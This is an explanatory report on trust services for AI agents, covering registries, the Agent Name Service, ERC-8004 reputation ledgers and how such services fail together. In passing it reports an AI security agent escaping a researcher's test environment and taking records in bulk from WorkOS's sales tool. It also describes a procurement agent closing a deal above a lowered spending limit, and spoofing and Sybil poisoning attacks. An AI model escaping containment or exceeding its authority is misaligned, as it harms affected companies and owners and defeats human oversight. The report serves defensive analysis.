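# How shared trust services for AI agents fail, and what redundancy they need

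## What a shared trust service is and how AI agents use one

A shared trust service, or trust oracle, is a service that many AI agents query to check whether a counterpart is genuine, reliable or safe. An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to work towards a goal by repeatedly planning a step, acting through software tools and observing the result. Agents increasingly deal with agents, tools and businesses outside their own organisation. They often have no earlier dealings to judge these by, so they look them up in a trust service. The relying agent is the one that queries the service and acts on the answer, and the provider is the agent, tool or business being checked.

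Shared trust services are much older than AI. The domain name system and certificate authorities play this role for the internet, and credit rating agencies play it for lenders. One body does the checking so that thousands of others don't have to. But if that body is offline, mistaken, deceived or bribed, everyone who relies on it has the same problem at the same time.

The word "oracle" comes from blockchain engineering, where it means the component that fetches outside data for a program. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that reads New York's weather from a particular website. An oracle can guarantee that the report came from that site, but not that the report is correct. Every lookup an agent makes has much the same limit, because knowing where an answer came from does not establish that it is true.

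### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a small company's purchasing agent needs to buy about $4,000 of server parts, and none of the company's usual suppliers has them. The agent has to find a seller it has never dealt with, decide whether to trust it, and pay or refuse.

An agent looking for a tool or another agent begins with a registry, a list in which agents or tools are entered so that others can find them. Two protocols shape what it finds there. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent uses a tool, while Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how one agent delegates work to another. An A2A agent describes itself in an agent card, a machine-readable file with its name, skills, required login method and endpoint (the network address at which it answers). The A2A project's documentation gives three ways to obtain a card: from a fixed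 path on the provider's own domain, from a curated registry that clients can search by skill, or from settings a developer has already entered. Only the registry helps a client find an agent it doesn't know, since the other two methods require it to know where to look. Google Cloud's *Call an agent using its registry A2A endpoint* describes a commercial version, in which a client looks up an agent's address in the company's registry and then calls it.

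A registry entry proves only that someone entered it under that registry's rules, which can be minimal. The official MCP registry ties each server's name to a GitHub account or internet domain that the publisher controls, but it leaves security scanning to others. An entry also doesn't prove that the server is still reachable. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 endpoints from two public registries, and only 76 (42.5%) accepted a connection. The rate was 69% for the official registry and 37% for Smithery, a large commercial one. The skills listed on a card are the provider's description of itself.

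The purchasing agent next checks the supplier's identity. It looks up the supplier's address, opens an encrypted connection and checks the server's certificate. If the card has a digital signature, the agent can check that too. Ghumare says this matters because of an attack called shadowing, in which a false card copies a trusted one and changes only the endpoint, so that work and money go to the attacker. A valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a certain key signed it. Ghumare treats whether that holder is worth dealing with as a separate decision. A swindler can register a plausible domain, obtain a valid certificate for it and sign a card, and all these checks will correctly succeed.

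So the agent looks for evidence of conduct, such as a reputation score, which is a number computed from past feedback about a provider. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) separates reputation, the public record of an agent's reliability, from trust, the private threshold that each buyer sets for each task. A score that is high enough for a $40 order may be too low for a $4,000 one. The score proves only that the recorded feedback yields this number under the service's formula, so the buyer still doesn't know whether the reviewers were real and separate from one another, or whether their experience is relevant. The paper also points out that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

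A safety verdict is a scanner's or evaluator's judgement that a tool, skill or agent is safe to use. In Sohail's study, the scanner looked for hidden instructions in the descriptions of a server's tools, scored each server from 0 to 100, and labelled it safe at 70 or above. It could examine only seven of the 76 reachable servers, all of which passed, because 63 required a login and six failed to complete a connection. The purchasing agent would have found no verdict from such a scan for most providers in that sample, and would have needed a policy for missing verdicts as well as bad ones.

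Some registries combine these steps. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a registry on Amazon's cloud that returns an agent's name, capabilities, evaluation scores and endpoint in a single search reply. This is convenient, but a single fault can corrupt both the choice of supplier and the check on that choice.

Finally, the agent pays or refuses. A2A leaves payment to separate protocols. A completed payment proves only that money moved under some authorisation, and none of the earlier steps establishes that the parts will arrive. The authorisation itself may be out of date. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives a hypothetical case in which a procurement agent reads its spending limit of $20,000 at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days. Its owner then notices a mistake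 and lowers the limit to $10,000, but the agent does not check again and closes the deal above the new limit. Registry entries, certificates, scores and verdicts can also go out of date between the lookup and the payment.

### Three older trust services

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach one another. A program normally sends its query to a resolver, a server run by an internet provider or a company such as Google or Cloudflare. The resolver works down a hierarchy: root servers direct it to the servers for .com, which direct it to the servers that the domain's owner has chosen, which return the address. The resolver keeps the answer for a period that the owner sets, and gives it to everyone else who asks in the meantime. DNS is therefore a shared trust service at two levels, since all visitors to a site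 depend on the same few servers at the bottom of the hierarchy, and all customers of a resolver depend on its stored copy. Sohail cites measurements by Moura and colleagues in which a few cloud providers handled a disproportionate share of DNS traffic. DNS shows only where a name currently leads, not who is behind it.

A certificate authority signs certificates that tie an internet name to a cryptographic key. Before signing, it checks that the applicant controls the name, typically by having the applicant place a code on the website or in the domain's DNS records. A forged DNS answer during this check can therefore result in a genuine certificate for an applicant who doesn't control the name. When the purchasing agent connects, the supplier's server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching key. The agent's software accepts this if the signature traces back to an authority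 on a built-in list. Makers of browsers and operating systems maintain the main lists. In general, any authority on a list can vouch for any name. This makes the service shared in an unusually strong sense, because a client depends on the care of every listed authority, including those that neither it nor its supplier does business with. An authority can revoke a certificate before it expires, but this protects the client only if it receives notice of the revocation.

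A credit rating agency publishes opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, usually as letter grades such as AAA or BB. Three firms, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, issue most of the world's ratings, and the borrower usually pays for them. Investors use ratings because studying every bond themselves would cost too much. Many fund rules, loan contracts and regulations also refer to ratings, so a single downgrade can push many holders to sell the same bond at once. An error in a rating can stay hidden longer than one in a DNS answer or a certificate. A wrong address tends to show up within minutes, when a connection fails or the wrong page loads, whereas a wrong rating may look fine for years, until hard times strain the borrower's finances. Reputation scores and safety verdicts for agents seem closer to credit ratings in this respect, because they are judgements about future conduct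 and a single purchase provides only weak evidence of whether they are right.

### Five ways such a service fails

If the trust service is unreachable, the relying agent must either proceed without an answer (fail open) or stop (fail closed). If the purchasing agent fails closed, the company waits for its server parts, whereas if it fails open, the agent sends $4,000 to a supplier that nobody has checked.

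A mistake in the service itself, such as a bug in the scoring formula, may also give everyone who asks the same wrong answer, even when the service is running and its data are sound.

Poisoning means feeding the service false data so that it gives false answers. The usual method with reputation scores is to create Sybil identities, which are many identities that one party controls but that pose as separate parties. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that uses three of its identities to report good dealings with a fourth. The service then correctly computes a high score from the false reports.

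In an impersonation (or spoofing) attack, the relying agent sends its query to a forged endpoint, where the attacker can approve whatever they want without tampering with the real service.

The last failure is capture, in which a rater comes to serve the interests of those it rates, those who pay it or those who own it. This can happen without a malfunction or break-in, because the people who run the service may only have to relax a standard or put off an awkward downgrade.

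These failures can occur together, as when an attacker knocks a service offline to steer its users to a forgery. Only an outage is obvious to the relying agent. In the other cases, the agent receives a prompt, well-formed answer that is wrong, and asking again, the standard remedy for network trouble, will usually produce the same answer.

### Ten thousand agents and one error

Suppose 10,000 agents each make one check, and each check has a 1% chance of error. If the errors are independent, about 100 checks will be wrong. The standard deviation is about 10, so nearly every round of 10,000 checks will have between 70 and 130 errors.

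If all the agents instead ask one service, which has a 1% chance each round of being wrong for everybody, the 10,000 checks still produce an average of 100 errors per round. But about 99% of rounds have no errors, and in the rest all 10,000 checks are wrong. The standard deviation is about 995 errors.

Both results come from one formula. For N agents, each with error probability p, and a correlation r between the errors of any two of them, the average number of errors is Np and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]. The correlation does not affect the average, but in the variance it is multiplied by N − 1, which is almost 10,000 here, so a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 100. The spread also grows when agents share only in part, as when ten services that fail independently serve 1,000 agents each.

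| Arrangement | Average errors | Standard deviation | Chance of 1,000 or more errors | Chance that all 10,000 err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent checks | 100 | 10 | practically nil | practically nil |
| Ten independent services | 100 | 315 | 9.6% | practically nil |
| One shared service | 100 | 995 | 1% | 1% |

Dividing the agents among ten services makes large failures more frequent but a total failure almost impossible. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harm grows with the number of errors. If each error costs somebody $50 and has no further consequences, the arrangements cost the same over time, and how the errors are spread across rounds hardly matters. The spread matters a great deal when the capacity to absorb errors is limited, as with a guarantee fund that can reimburse 500 defrauded buyers per round. If errors are independent, the fund practically never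 runs out. If all the agents share one service, it runs out in one round out of a hundred and leaves 9,500 buyers unpaid, an average of 95 per round, even though the average number of errors is the same. Banks that must reverse payments and staff who must review disputed orders have similar limits.

Each relying agent's own risk is 1% in every row of the table, so it has no reason of its own to pay extra for a less popular service, even though crowding harms the group.

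Sharing may also lower the error rate, because a specialised service has the resources to run checks that a lone agent cannot. If the shared service errs only 0.1% of the time, the average falls from 100 errors to 10, though one round in a thousand still goes wrong for everybody. However, the arithmetic treats errors as random. A fraudster who discovers that a popular service wrongly approves a certain kind of supplier will send as much business as possible through the service before anyone fixes the error, and sharing then raises the average number of errors as well as the spread.

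### How far agents already rely on such services

Any agent that opens a secure connection to a named website already depends on DNS and certificate authorities. Trust services made specifically for agents are newer, and the evidence on their use is uneven.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest counts. On 3 August 2026, it found 386,665 agent identities and 527,270 feedback records under ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and ratings on public blockchains. Identities and feedback were concentrated on different networks. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the feedback, about one record for every twenty identities. Base had about a tenth of the identities and 79% of the feedback. The paper also counted 11.64 million payments on Base in 30 days through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay each other automatically.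 These payments totaled $639,049, an average of about five and a half cents each. The counts don't show how many buyers checked a score before paying, which would directly measure reliance on the scores.

Agents can also make larger purchases. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases. But they describe the identity registries and reputation mechanisms for open environments as "largely immature", and the companies they consulted mostly used agents internally or kept customer-facing ones on narrow tasks. Meanwhile, agents have become able to do more when they rely on a bad answer. According to *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), the researcher Stein monitored 177,436 public MCP tools between November 2024 and February 2026, and the share that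 can change something outside the agent, rather than only read information, rose from 27% to 65%.

The evidence of shared dependence is firmer one level down, in the networks through which agents reach their tools. Of the 76 reachable servers in Sohail's sample, 65 (85.5%) were on Cloudflare's network. The sample is small and dates from June 2025, and 56 of the 76 servers were Smithery's, all under one domain. But the sampling doesn't fully explain the concentration, because even if every Smithery server was on Cloudflare, nine of the other 20 must have been as well. A fault in Cloudflare's network could cut off many apparently separate providers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

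All this shows exposure to correlated failure, but few such failures have been recorded. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that agents that share a base model or tools may fail together, but that empirical evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) still counted managing multi-agent risks among the less mature areas of practice. Few agents had yet relied on common ratings for anything expensive, so the shortage of recorded failures is weak evidence that the services are safe. For now, most of the direct evidence comes from the older services, which have had decades in which to fail.

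## The case for one common identity system for agents

Extending the older services to agents could let agents check strangers. Advocates want every agent to have a name that any other agent can verify, under an open standard that no single company owns. The most prominent version is the Agent Name Service (ANS), which ties an agent's identity to an internet domain name. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, supplied the original code. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, adopted ANS on 10 November 2026 with the support of eleven organisations.

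### The argument against private systems

Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, says that without DNS, a name like Amazon.com could not have become a trusted commercial identity, because users would have had little basis for knowing whether it led to Amazon's servers or to an imitation. Sine, GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, expects agents to have the same trouble with airlines, merchants and payment companies. Sine argues that if each large platform solves this problem privately, its agents will work best with its preferred merchants and payment providers.

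Suppose three closed platforms each hold a third of all agents, and none recognises the others' identities. Two agents that meet at random share a platform about one time in three. Otherwise, the buying agent must either turn away a supplier that may be trustworthy or deal with it without checking its identity. The supplier could join all three platforms, but would face three sets of rules and perhaps three sets of fees. Bladel (2026), in *ANS*, a set of GoDaddy slides for a meeting of domain-name companies, calls this future "closed gardens" and warns of app-store fees, opaque governance and captive markets. Neither Sine nor Bladel names a platform that already treats outside agents this way, so this part of the case is a forecast. It seems plausible, since a platform that earns money from its members has little reason to make outsiders easy to check.

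Sine also describes a danger beyond impersonation. In the scenario, a company uses a procurement agent to compare suppliers. One of the suppliers buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. The customer sees no change. Sine argues that without a shared identity layer, businesses may have no reliable way to detect such a shift.

In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar argues that no company can or should vouch for every party to every transaction, and that proprietary fixes leave gaps where they meet. Shikiar is chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords. He cites payment cards as a warning, because US fraud losses had passed $16 billion by 2014 before the industry there moved from magnetic stripes to chips.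 He wants a standard to provide proof of what an agent is and who deployed it, limits set by the person it acts for, and a way to trace each action to that person, who can withdraw the authority at any time.

A common identity system does not require a single body to judge whether agents are trustworthy, and this may be the best reply to the worry about a single point of failure. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, a draft specification by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), limits ANS to identity and leaves audits and behavioural scores to competing outside bodies. Because an agent's domain name stays the same when its software changes, a rater can follow the agent's record across versions, and a buyer can compare several raters' findings. Without a common name, the buyer may not know whether two ratings concern the same agent.

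The advocates also stand to gain. In slides, Bladel compares an estimate of more than a billion agents by 2030 with some 350 million registered domain names, and asks domain companies to build ANS into the DNS and certificate services they sell. An agent can use a subdomain of a name its owner already has, so not every agent would need a new domain name. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* lists Cloudflare, the certificate seller DigiCert and the DNS company Infoblox among the supporters. Shikiar proposes to build agent authorisation on the kind of standard that the FIDO Alliance promotes. These interests are a good reason to compare the promises with the specification, though they don't make the argument wrong.

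### How an agent gets its name

Suppose the supplier of server parts runs a sales agent at sales.example.com. In the April 2026 draft by Courtney and colleagues, the agent's full name is ans://v1.0.0.sales.example.com, which joins a version number to the domain. The supplier sends a registration authority the domain, the version, at least one endpoint and a certificate request. The authority then checks whether the supplier controls the domain, in the same way a certificate authority does.

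The agent needs two certificates. A public certificate authority issues an ordinary website certificate for sales.example.com. A private certificate authority, acting for the registration authority, issues an identity certificate that contains the full name with its version number. Industry rules forbid public authorities to put names of this form in website certificates, so the design needs a private authority. Whenever the supplier changes the agent's software, it must register a new version and get a new identity certificate, but the website certificate can stay in place.

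The registration authority then signs a record of the registration and submits it to a transparency log, a public record in which anyone can detect a deleted or altered entry. The log's software hashes each record to produce a short fingerprint that changes if the record changes. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one value, the root, remains. The operator signs the root. To prove that the log contains a certain record, the operator supplies the neighbouring fingerprints along the path from that record to the root, and the checker recomputes the root from the record and these fingerprints. This takes about log₂ *n* fingerprints for a log of *n* records, or about 30 for a billion records. The operator can also prove that the log has only added records since an earlier root.

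Finally, the supplier publishes DNS records that point to the agent's description and to its log entry.

### What the relying agent checks

Courtney and colleagues give the relying agent three levels of checking. Bronze is the certificate check that every secure connection already makes, so ANS adds nothing at this level. Silver also compares the server's certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's DNS records, which counts only if the domain uses DNSSEC, a system that signs DNS answers. Gold adds the proof from the transparency log. The levels describe what a particular client has checked, so two clients that deal with the same agent may reach different levels, and even Gold does not show that the agent is honest.

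The project has since reorganised the checks. According to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an automated French news summary, the relying agent now confirms three facts about one certificate: the log contains it for this agent, the registration is valid and unrevoked, and the other party holds the matching private key. It can do this online, or offline with a signed receipt from the log and a short-lived status token. The offline route suits a shared service because agents can keep checking one another without a live query to the central service. However, a revocation can take up to 2 hours and 10 minutes to take effect offline, so an agent that buys at two o'clock could accept a supplier whose registration the authority revoked at noon.

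All seven ANS documents remain drafts, with version numbers of 0.1.0 or 0.2.0. The Agent Name Service website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes them as "drafts under active development", although the Linux Foundation's announcement called the specification "now formalized". On 16 November a GoDaddy employee proposed changing the documents' status to "Active", but the project had not accepted the change by 19 November.

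The drafts also leave out some of the stronger protections. Le Fil IA reports that they do not require DNSSEC, that the identity certificate is optional, and that the project has postponed support for Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs), the standard codes that identify companies. The optional certificate is a retreat from GoDaddy's earlier design document, *Agent Name Service*, which stated that the identity certificate and the log "are the protocol, not optional extensions". The software was also immature. A June review by the Cloud Security Alliance, cited by CircleID, found that the reference implementation used mock cryptography for demonstration.

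### Finding an agent and trusting it

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), the first version of the idea, proposed a universal directory for both identity and search. In the current design, the registration authority publishes registrations but no longer answers searches. Anyone can build a search service from the published registrations.

*ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) defines a separate protocol for finding tools and agents, Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), which was at version 0.91 in August. At present, a developer usually installs each tool in advance, and the language model reads every tool's description before picking one, which is impractical with thousands of tools. Under ARD, a publisher describes its agent once, on its own domain. Search services index the description, and clients query these services instead of loading every description into their models. The specification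 keeps the publisher's identity and its verification separate from the search interface. A purchasing agent can therefore search for suppliers that may sell server parts, but it still has to check who a supplier is, for instance through ANS. One search service, ANS Finder, already combines search with identity by implementing ARD for agents with ANS identities.

ARD also supports federation, which lets a search cover registries run by different organisations. In one mode, a registry refers the client to other registries. Federation reduces any one search company's control, because a supplier that one registry omits may still appear in another. It protects less against false content, since several registries can index the same misleading description from the publisher's site.

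In practice, finding agents and deciding whether to trust them will probably not stay fully separate. Bu, Guha and Smith want search services to draw on publisher identity, compliance data and usage patterns. The *Agent Name Service* design document also proposes better placement in search results for agents with higher trust scores, which suppliers can raise by paying for stronger certificates. If an honest supplier ranks too low to be found, a relying agent never gets to verify it.

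### Why a verified name says little about conduct

Courtney and colleagues write that the registration authority answers one question, "Who are you?", and does not evaluate whether an agent is well governed or well behaved. Even that answer is limited, because a swindler with a look-alike domain can obtain genuine ANS records and a valid certificate. According to the design document, the impostor "starts cold", because the real supplier's history does not transfer to another domain. That protects a buyer who knows the right domain or can look up its history, but it does little for one meeting the supplier for the first time, since an honest newcomer also starts cold.

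When a platform hosts the supplier's agent at supplier.platform.example.com, the domain check identifies the platform rather than the supplier. A certificate that names the organisation, or an LEI, could link the agent to the supplier, but ANS requires neither.

Some public claims about ANS go further than the specification. Sine writes that businesses can use it to verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version. But according to the design document, the version is only a label that the operator declares, with no cryptographic link to the running code. Sine also expects ANS to confirm what agents may do, but according to the Agent Name Service website, that is left to applications. ANS therefore does not meet Shikiar's demand for limits set by the person behind the agent. TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?* reports that GoDaddy, which runs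 its own ANS registry, gives registered agents a badge. GoDaddy says the badge helps users tell vetted agents from potentially malicious ones. If the badge requires only the minimum ANS registration, a malicious agent with a domain can get one too.

Sine's example of the purchased procurement agent is a hard case for ANS. Courtney and colleagues provide three ways to detect a change of control. The authority repeats the domain check at renewals and new versions, a monitor checks the registrar's record of who holds the domain, and the authority looks for a new operator registering under a domain that already has one. If the supplier buys the domain and registers it in its own name, the monitor may well detect the change, and the authority must then revoke the old registration. But if the supplier buys the whole company that owns the agent, the registered holder can stay the same and the new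 management will pass the domain check, so the three methods may all miss the change. The nudge may be a single line added to the agent's instructions, and ANS would record it as a new version only if the new owner declared one.

Identity gives people someone to hold responsible for what an agent does. On 30 October 2026, an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment took records in bulk from a sales tool at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. According to CircleID, WorkOS could not find the agent's owner until the researcher read the public notice and wrote in. A verified name would have shortened the search, but an escaped agent has little reason to present one, so WorkOS's tool would have had to refuse callers without a name. A name also deters misconduct only if its owner would mind losing it, and a fraudster can replace a cheap domain in minutes.

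### The parties on whom ANS still depends

ANS has no single owner, but an agent that uses it depends on many parties. Courtney and colleagues describe most of these parties' roles, and one organisation can fill several of them.

| Party | Role | What a fault or dishonest act could do |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar and registry | Record who holds the domain | Let a hijacker pass the control check |
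| DNS provider | Publishes the domain's records | Misdirect clients or help a false applicant |
| Registration authority | Checks control and records the agent | Register an impostor |
| Public certificate authority | Issues the website certificate | Certify an impostor's server |
| Private certificate authority | Issues the identity certificate | Certify a false agent name |
| Log operator | Signs the log's roots | Put every record in doubt if its key leaks |
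| Outside ledger | Keeps dated copies of the roots | Leave a rewritten log harder to detect |
| Integrity monitors | Compare live records with the log | Miss a changed record |
| Agent's operator or host | Holds the agent's keys and declares its version | Run different software under the same name |
| Developers of the ANS software kit | Write the code that creates keys and installs trusted certificates | Leak keys or install a false certificate |
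| Search services | Choose which agents a client sees | Hide a sound supplier |
| Auditors and raters | Judge security and conduct | Endorse a bad agent |
| Issuers of company identifiers | Link an agent to a legal entity | Link it to the wrong one |
| ANS steering committee | Governs the specification | Adopt a weak rule for everyone |

Some of these parties check one another. If an intruder breaks into one registration authority, for example, the log shows which registrations that authority handled. But Courtney and colleagues concede that the safeguards fail if the registration authority and the log operator collude, and their draft lets one company fill both roles. Their main remedy is the outside ledger, which neither party controls.

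They also hope for a market of many registration authorities, but leave this to future work. A central federation registry, itself another shared service, would then supply agents with the root certificates of every compliant authority. Having more authorities would make it easier to survive the loss of one, but an agent that accepted them all would depend on the least careful one, as browsers already do with certificate authorities.

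Rival designs shorten the list in different ways. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a German newsletter article, describes Groundmark, which has no central registration authority. An agent signs its own requests, its public key is stored in DNS and protected by DNSSEC, and an identity service confirms who operates the agent and must disclose how it checked. The agent still depends on DNS and the identity service. Verisign and Identity Digital, two other large domain companies, have also made proposals, some of which address search more than identity and could work alongside ANS. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, held a special session on the subject in July, but it had not led to a working group when Domain Brief reported on it, and advocates of one common system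 still have several candidates.

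## The case for an open rating ledger without an operator

ANS leaves ratings to outside bodies, so somebody still has to keep the record of how agents behave. A company that keeps this record can delete a bad review, refuse to list a newcomer or sell a better score, and outsiders who see only the final number may not notice. Ethernal, a blockchain software company, argues that a platform that owns the reputation system "controls who gets hired".

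Advocates of an open ledger want to record feedback on a public blockchain, a database that many computers copy and extend under common rules. No company can erase old entries, and new suppliers can join without anyone's approval. Because everyone can download the same records, a buyer who doubts a rater's score can recompute it or switch to a competing rater. A supplier that leaves a private marketplace may lose its reviews, but SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* points out that on an open ledger, ratings from one catalogue can inform the rankings in every other.

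An open ledger should also be hard to knock offline. Allen and colleagues write that blockchains are meant to stay available even if some of the parties running them are hostile. They note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although some other chains have had several. The design is therefore aimed mainly at preventing capture and outages. It does less to prevent poisoning, because a permanent record keeps false reviews along with honest ones.

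ERC-8004 is the most prominent version of the idea. People from the wallet maker MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, and it went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. According to CryptoSlate, Ethereum's official account said ERC-8004 would let AI services "interoperate without gatekeepers".

### The identity registry

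ERC-8004 defines three registries, for identity, reputation and validation. Each registry is a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain), and each chain normally has one copy of it.

The identity registry gives every agent a number and a token, and whoever holds the token owns the entry. The token points to a registration file, usually stored outside the chain, that gives the agent's name, description and endpoints. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should also link its operator, software version, permitted tasks and past behaviour, but ERC-8004 does not require the file to name an operator or a software version. An agent can choose to prove that it controls its endpoint's domain by hosting a file there, according to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, the documentation for one copy of the contracts.

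The owner can sell the token. The registry then clears the agent's payment address, and the new owner must prove control of another one. But the feedback stays with the agent's number, so the buyer acquires a reputation that somebody else earned. Because the sale is public, a careful rater could discount reviews from before it. RNWY, a rating service built on the ledger, instead offers an identity that its holder cannot transfer.

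### What a feedback record contains

Suppose the purchasing agent receives its server parts two days late and rates the seller 60 out of 100. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe how the reputation registry divides such a record:

| Place | Contents |
|---|---|
| The contract's storage, under the agent's number and the reviewer's address | The value, its number of decimal places, two tags, and whether the reviewer has revoked it |
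| The chain's event log | The endpoint, the location of a fuller feedback file, and the file's fingerprint |
| The feedback file, outside the chain | The agent, reviewer, time and value, and optionally the task, the tool and proof of payment |

The tags are free text explaining what the number measures. A value of 9977 with two decimal places and the tag "uptime" means 99.77% uptime. Other smart contracts can read the stored values but not the event log or the file. A reviewer who revokes a rating only marks it as revoked, so the original remains visible. Anyone can attach a response, and the seller might use one to show that it paid a refund.

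The optional feedback file is easier to lose than the rest of the entry. If somebody alters it, it no longer matches its fingerprint on the chain. But if it is stored on an ordinary web server and the host deletes it, it cannot be recovered from the chain. The promise that no company can delete an entry therefore holds for the number and tags, but not always for the evidence behind them.

The contract accepts feedback on an agent from anyone except the agent's owner and operators the owner has approved. It identifies them by their blockchain addresses, so an owner can rate their own agent from a new wallet. It also does not check that a reviewer has ever dealt with the agent.

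Earlier drafts of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) were stricter about who could leave feedback. In the first, the seller had to authorise a client to do so when it accepted the client's task. The deployed contract has no such step. Authorisation would have kept out strangers, including rivals who wanted to damage the seller's score. But it would also have let a seller refuse permission to a customer who seemed likely to complain, and it wouldn't have stopped the seller from authorising its own fake customers. Under the current rule, a cheated buyer can complain without the seller's consent.

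### A different score for each reader

The ledger holds no official score. A reader who wants a score gives the contract an agent's number, a list of reviewers and, optionally, one or two tags. The contract returns the unweighted average of the values in all matching records that have not been revoked.

Suppose the parts supplier has five quality ratings: three scores of 100 from unknown addresses, and scores of 40 and 60 from two companies the buyer knows. The overall average is 80, but the average from the two known companies is 50. If a monitoring service on the buyer's list has also recorded a response time of 560 milliseconds, and the buyer doesn't filter by tag, the average of the six numbers is a meaningless 160. The contract computes all three averages correctly, so the buyer has to know which one to request.

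Letting buyers choose their own lists of reviewers could reduce the risk of one error reaching everybody. A false rating affects only buyers whose lists include its author, so buyers' errors are less correlated when their lists differ. But if most buyers copy a default list from the same software kit, they will share its mistakes.

### The designers' own position

The designers do not claim that an average of all feedback shows whom to trust. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft of the standard, warned that false identities could inflate the scores of fake agents. It said the protocol contributed by making feedback public in a common format, and that "many players" were expected to build reputation systems on top, for instance by rating the reviewers. The contract now computes an average only if the reader names the reviewers to include. A post in the standard's discussion thread, also titled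 *ERC-8004*, explains that nobody was supposed to base trust on a single rating, because people would always combine ratings and weight them by the reviewer's reputation.

In an example from SATI's guide, a monitoring company tests agents' endpoints every week and publishes the results on the ledger. Readers could rely on the uptime results posted from that company's address and ignore everyone else's claims about uptime. Such measurements are probably more dependable than opinions, because a second company can repeat the test.

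The designers also want checks to get stronger as the stakes rise, from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. For higher-stakes tasks, they propose the validation registry. An agent's owner asks a specific validator to check a piece of work, and the validator publishes a result between 0 and 100. In one method, validators run the job again and can lose a deposit if they misreport the result. In another, a cryptographic proof shows that a given model produced the output. A third uses a protected area of a computer chip that can provide evidence of which code it ran.

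These methods suit computing tasks better than purchases. They could show that a sales agent calculated a quote correctly, but not that the server parts will arrive. The agent's owner also picks the validator, so a buyer has to decide which validators to believe, just as it does with reviewers.

The validation registry does not appear to be in official use yet. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment on a main network by 13 May 2026. In June, the standard's official list of contracts added 0G's blockchain with only identity and reputation registries, according to 0G Labs (2026). Chain.Love's documentation describes validation as still under discussion with specialists in protected hardware. *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026) still listed validation as "in development" when its live counter had passed 1.17 million registrations, apparently in November.

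This leaves only the reputation registry for tasks where its designers proposed something stronger. The services meant to rate reviewers were not ready either. Xiong and colleagues wrote that this layer "does not yet exist", and they found widespread signs of coordinated reviews.

### How many agents have registered

Registrations have grown quickly. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted them on 16 chains in an updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents*. ASPERN, a commercial data service, publishes a running total. The counts below cover different sets of chains and use different tests of a usable file, so they show the direction of growth better than its exact rate.

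| Source | Date in 2026 | Registrations | Share with a usable file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 13 May | 173,473 | About 7% (valid and lists a service) |
| Shen and colleagues | 1 September | 530,266 | Not measured |
| ASPERN | 21 October | 941,317 | 22% (readable) |
| Lehmann | Around November | 1,172,447 | 7.5% (valid and retrievable) |

The 7% in the first row combines 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. Xiong and colleagues describe these agents' endpoints as "live" in their abstract, but they checked only whether the file listed a service. ASPERN contacted the services, and about a quarter of the hosts it tried (683 of 2,579) answered. One host can serve many agents, so the share of agents that answer may be different. But if only about 7% of registrations list a service and many of those services don't answer, probably no more than a few per cent of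 registered agents work.

The reasons for the empty entries differ between chains. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no registration file, and batch transactions, which register many agents at once, had created 48% of the entries. On BNB Smart Chain, 83% had a valid file, but few of these listed a service. Some entries have ordinary explanations. For example, the platform Nookplot appears to have registered 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. Still, letting honest newcomers register without permission also lets in empty entries, and the registry doesn't mark which entries are empty.

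ASPERN found that about a tenth of registered agents, or 93,000, had at least one rating. A buyer cannot compute a score for the rest, whatever filter it chooses.

### How central services return

To use the ledger well, a buyer must collect records, fetch the files behind them, investigate the reviewers and choose a formula. The records are also scattered across chains. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, describes an agent whose owner had registered it on three chains. The agent had a separate number and reputation score on each, and nothing on the chains proved that they belonged to the same agent. A registration file can list an agent's other registrations, but nobody verifies the list.

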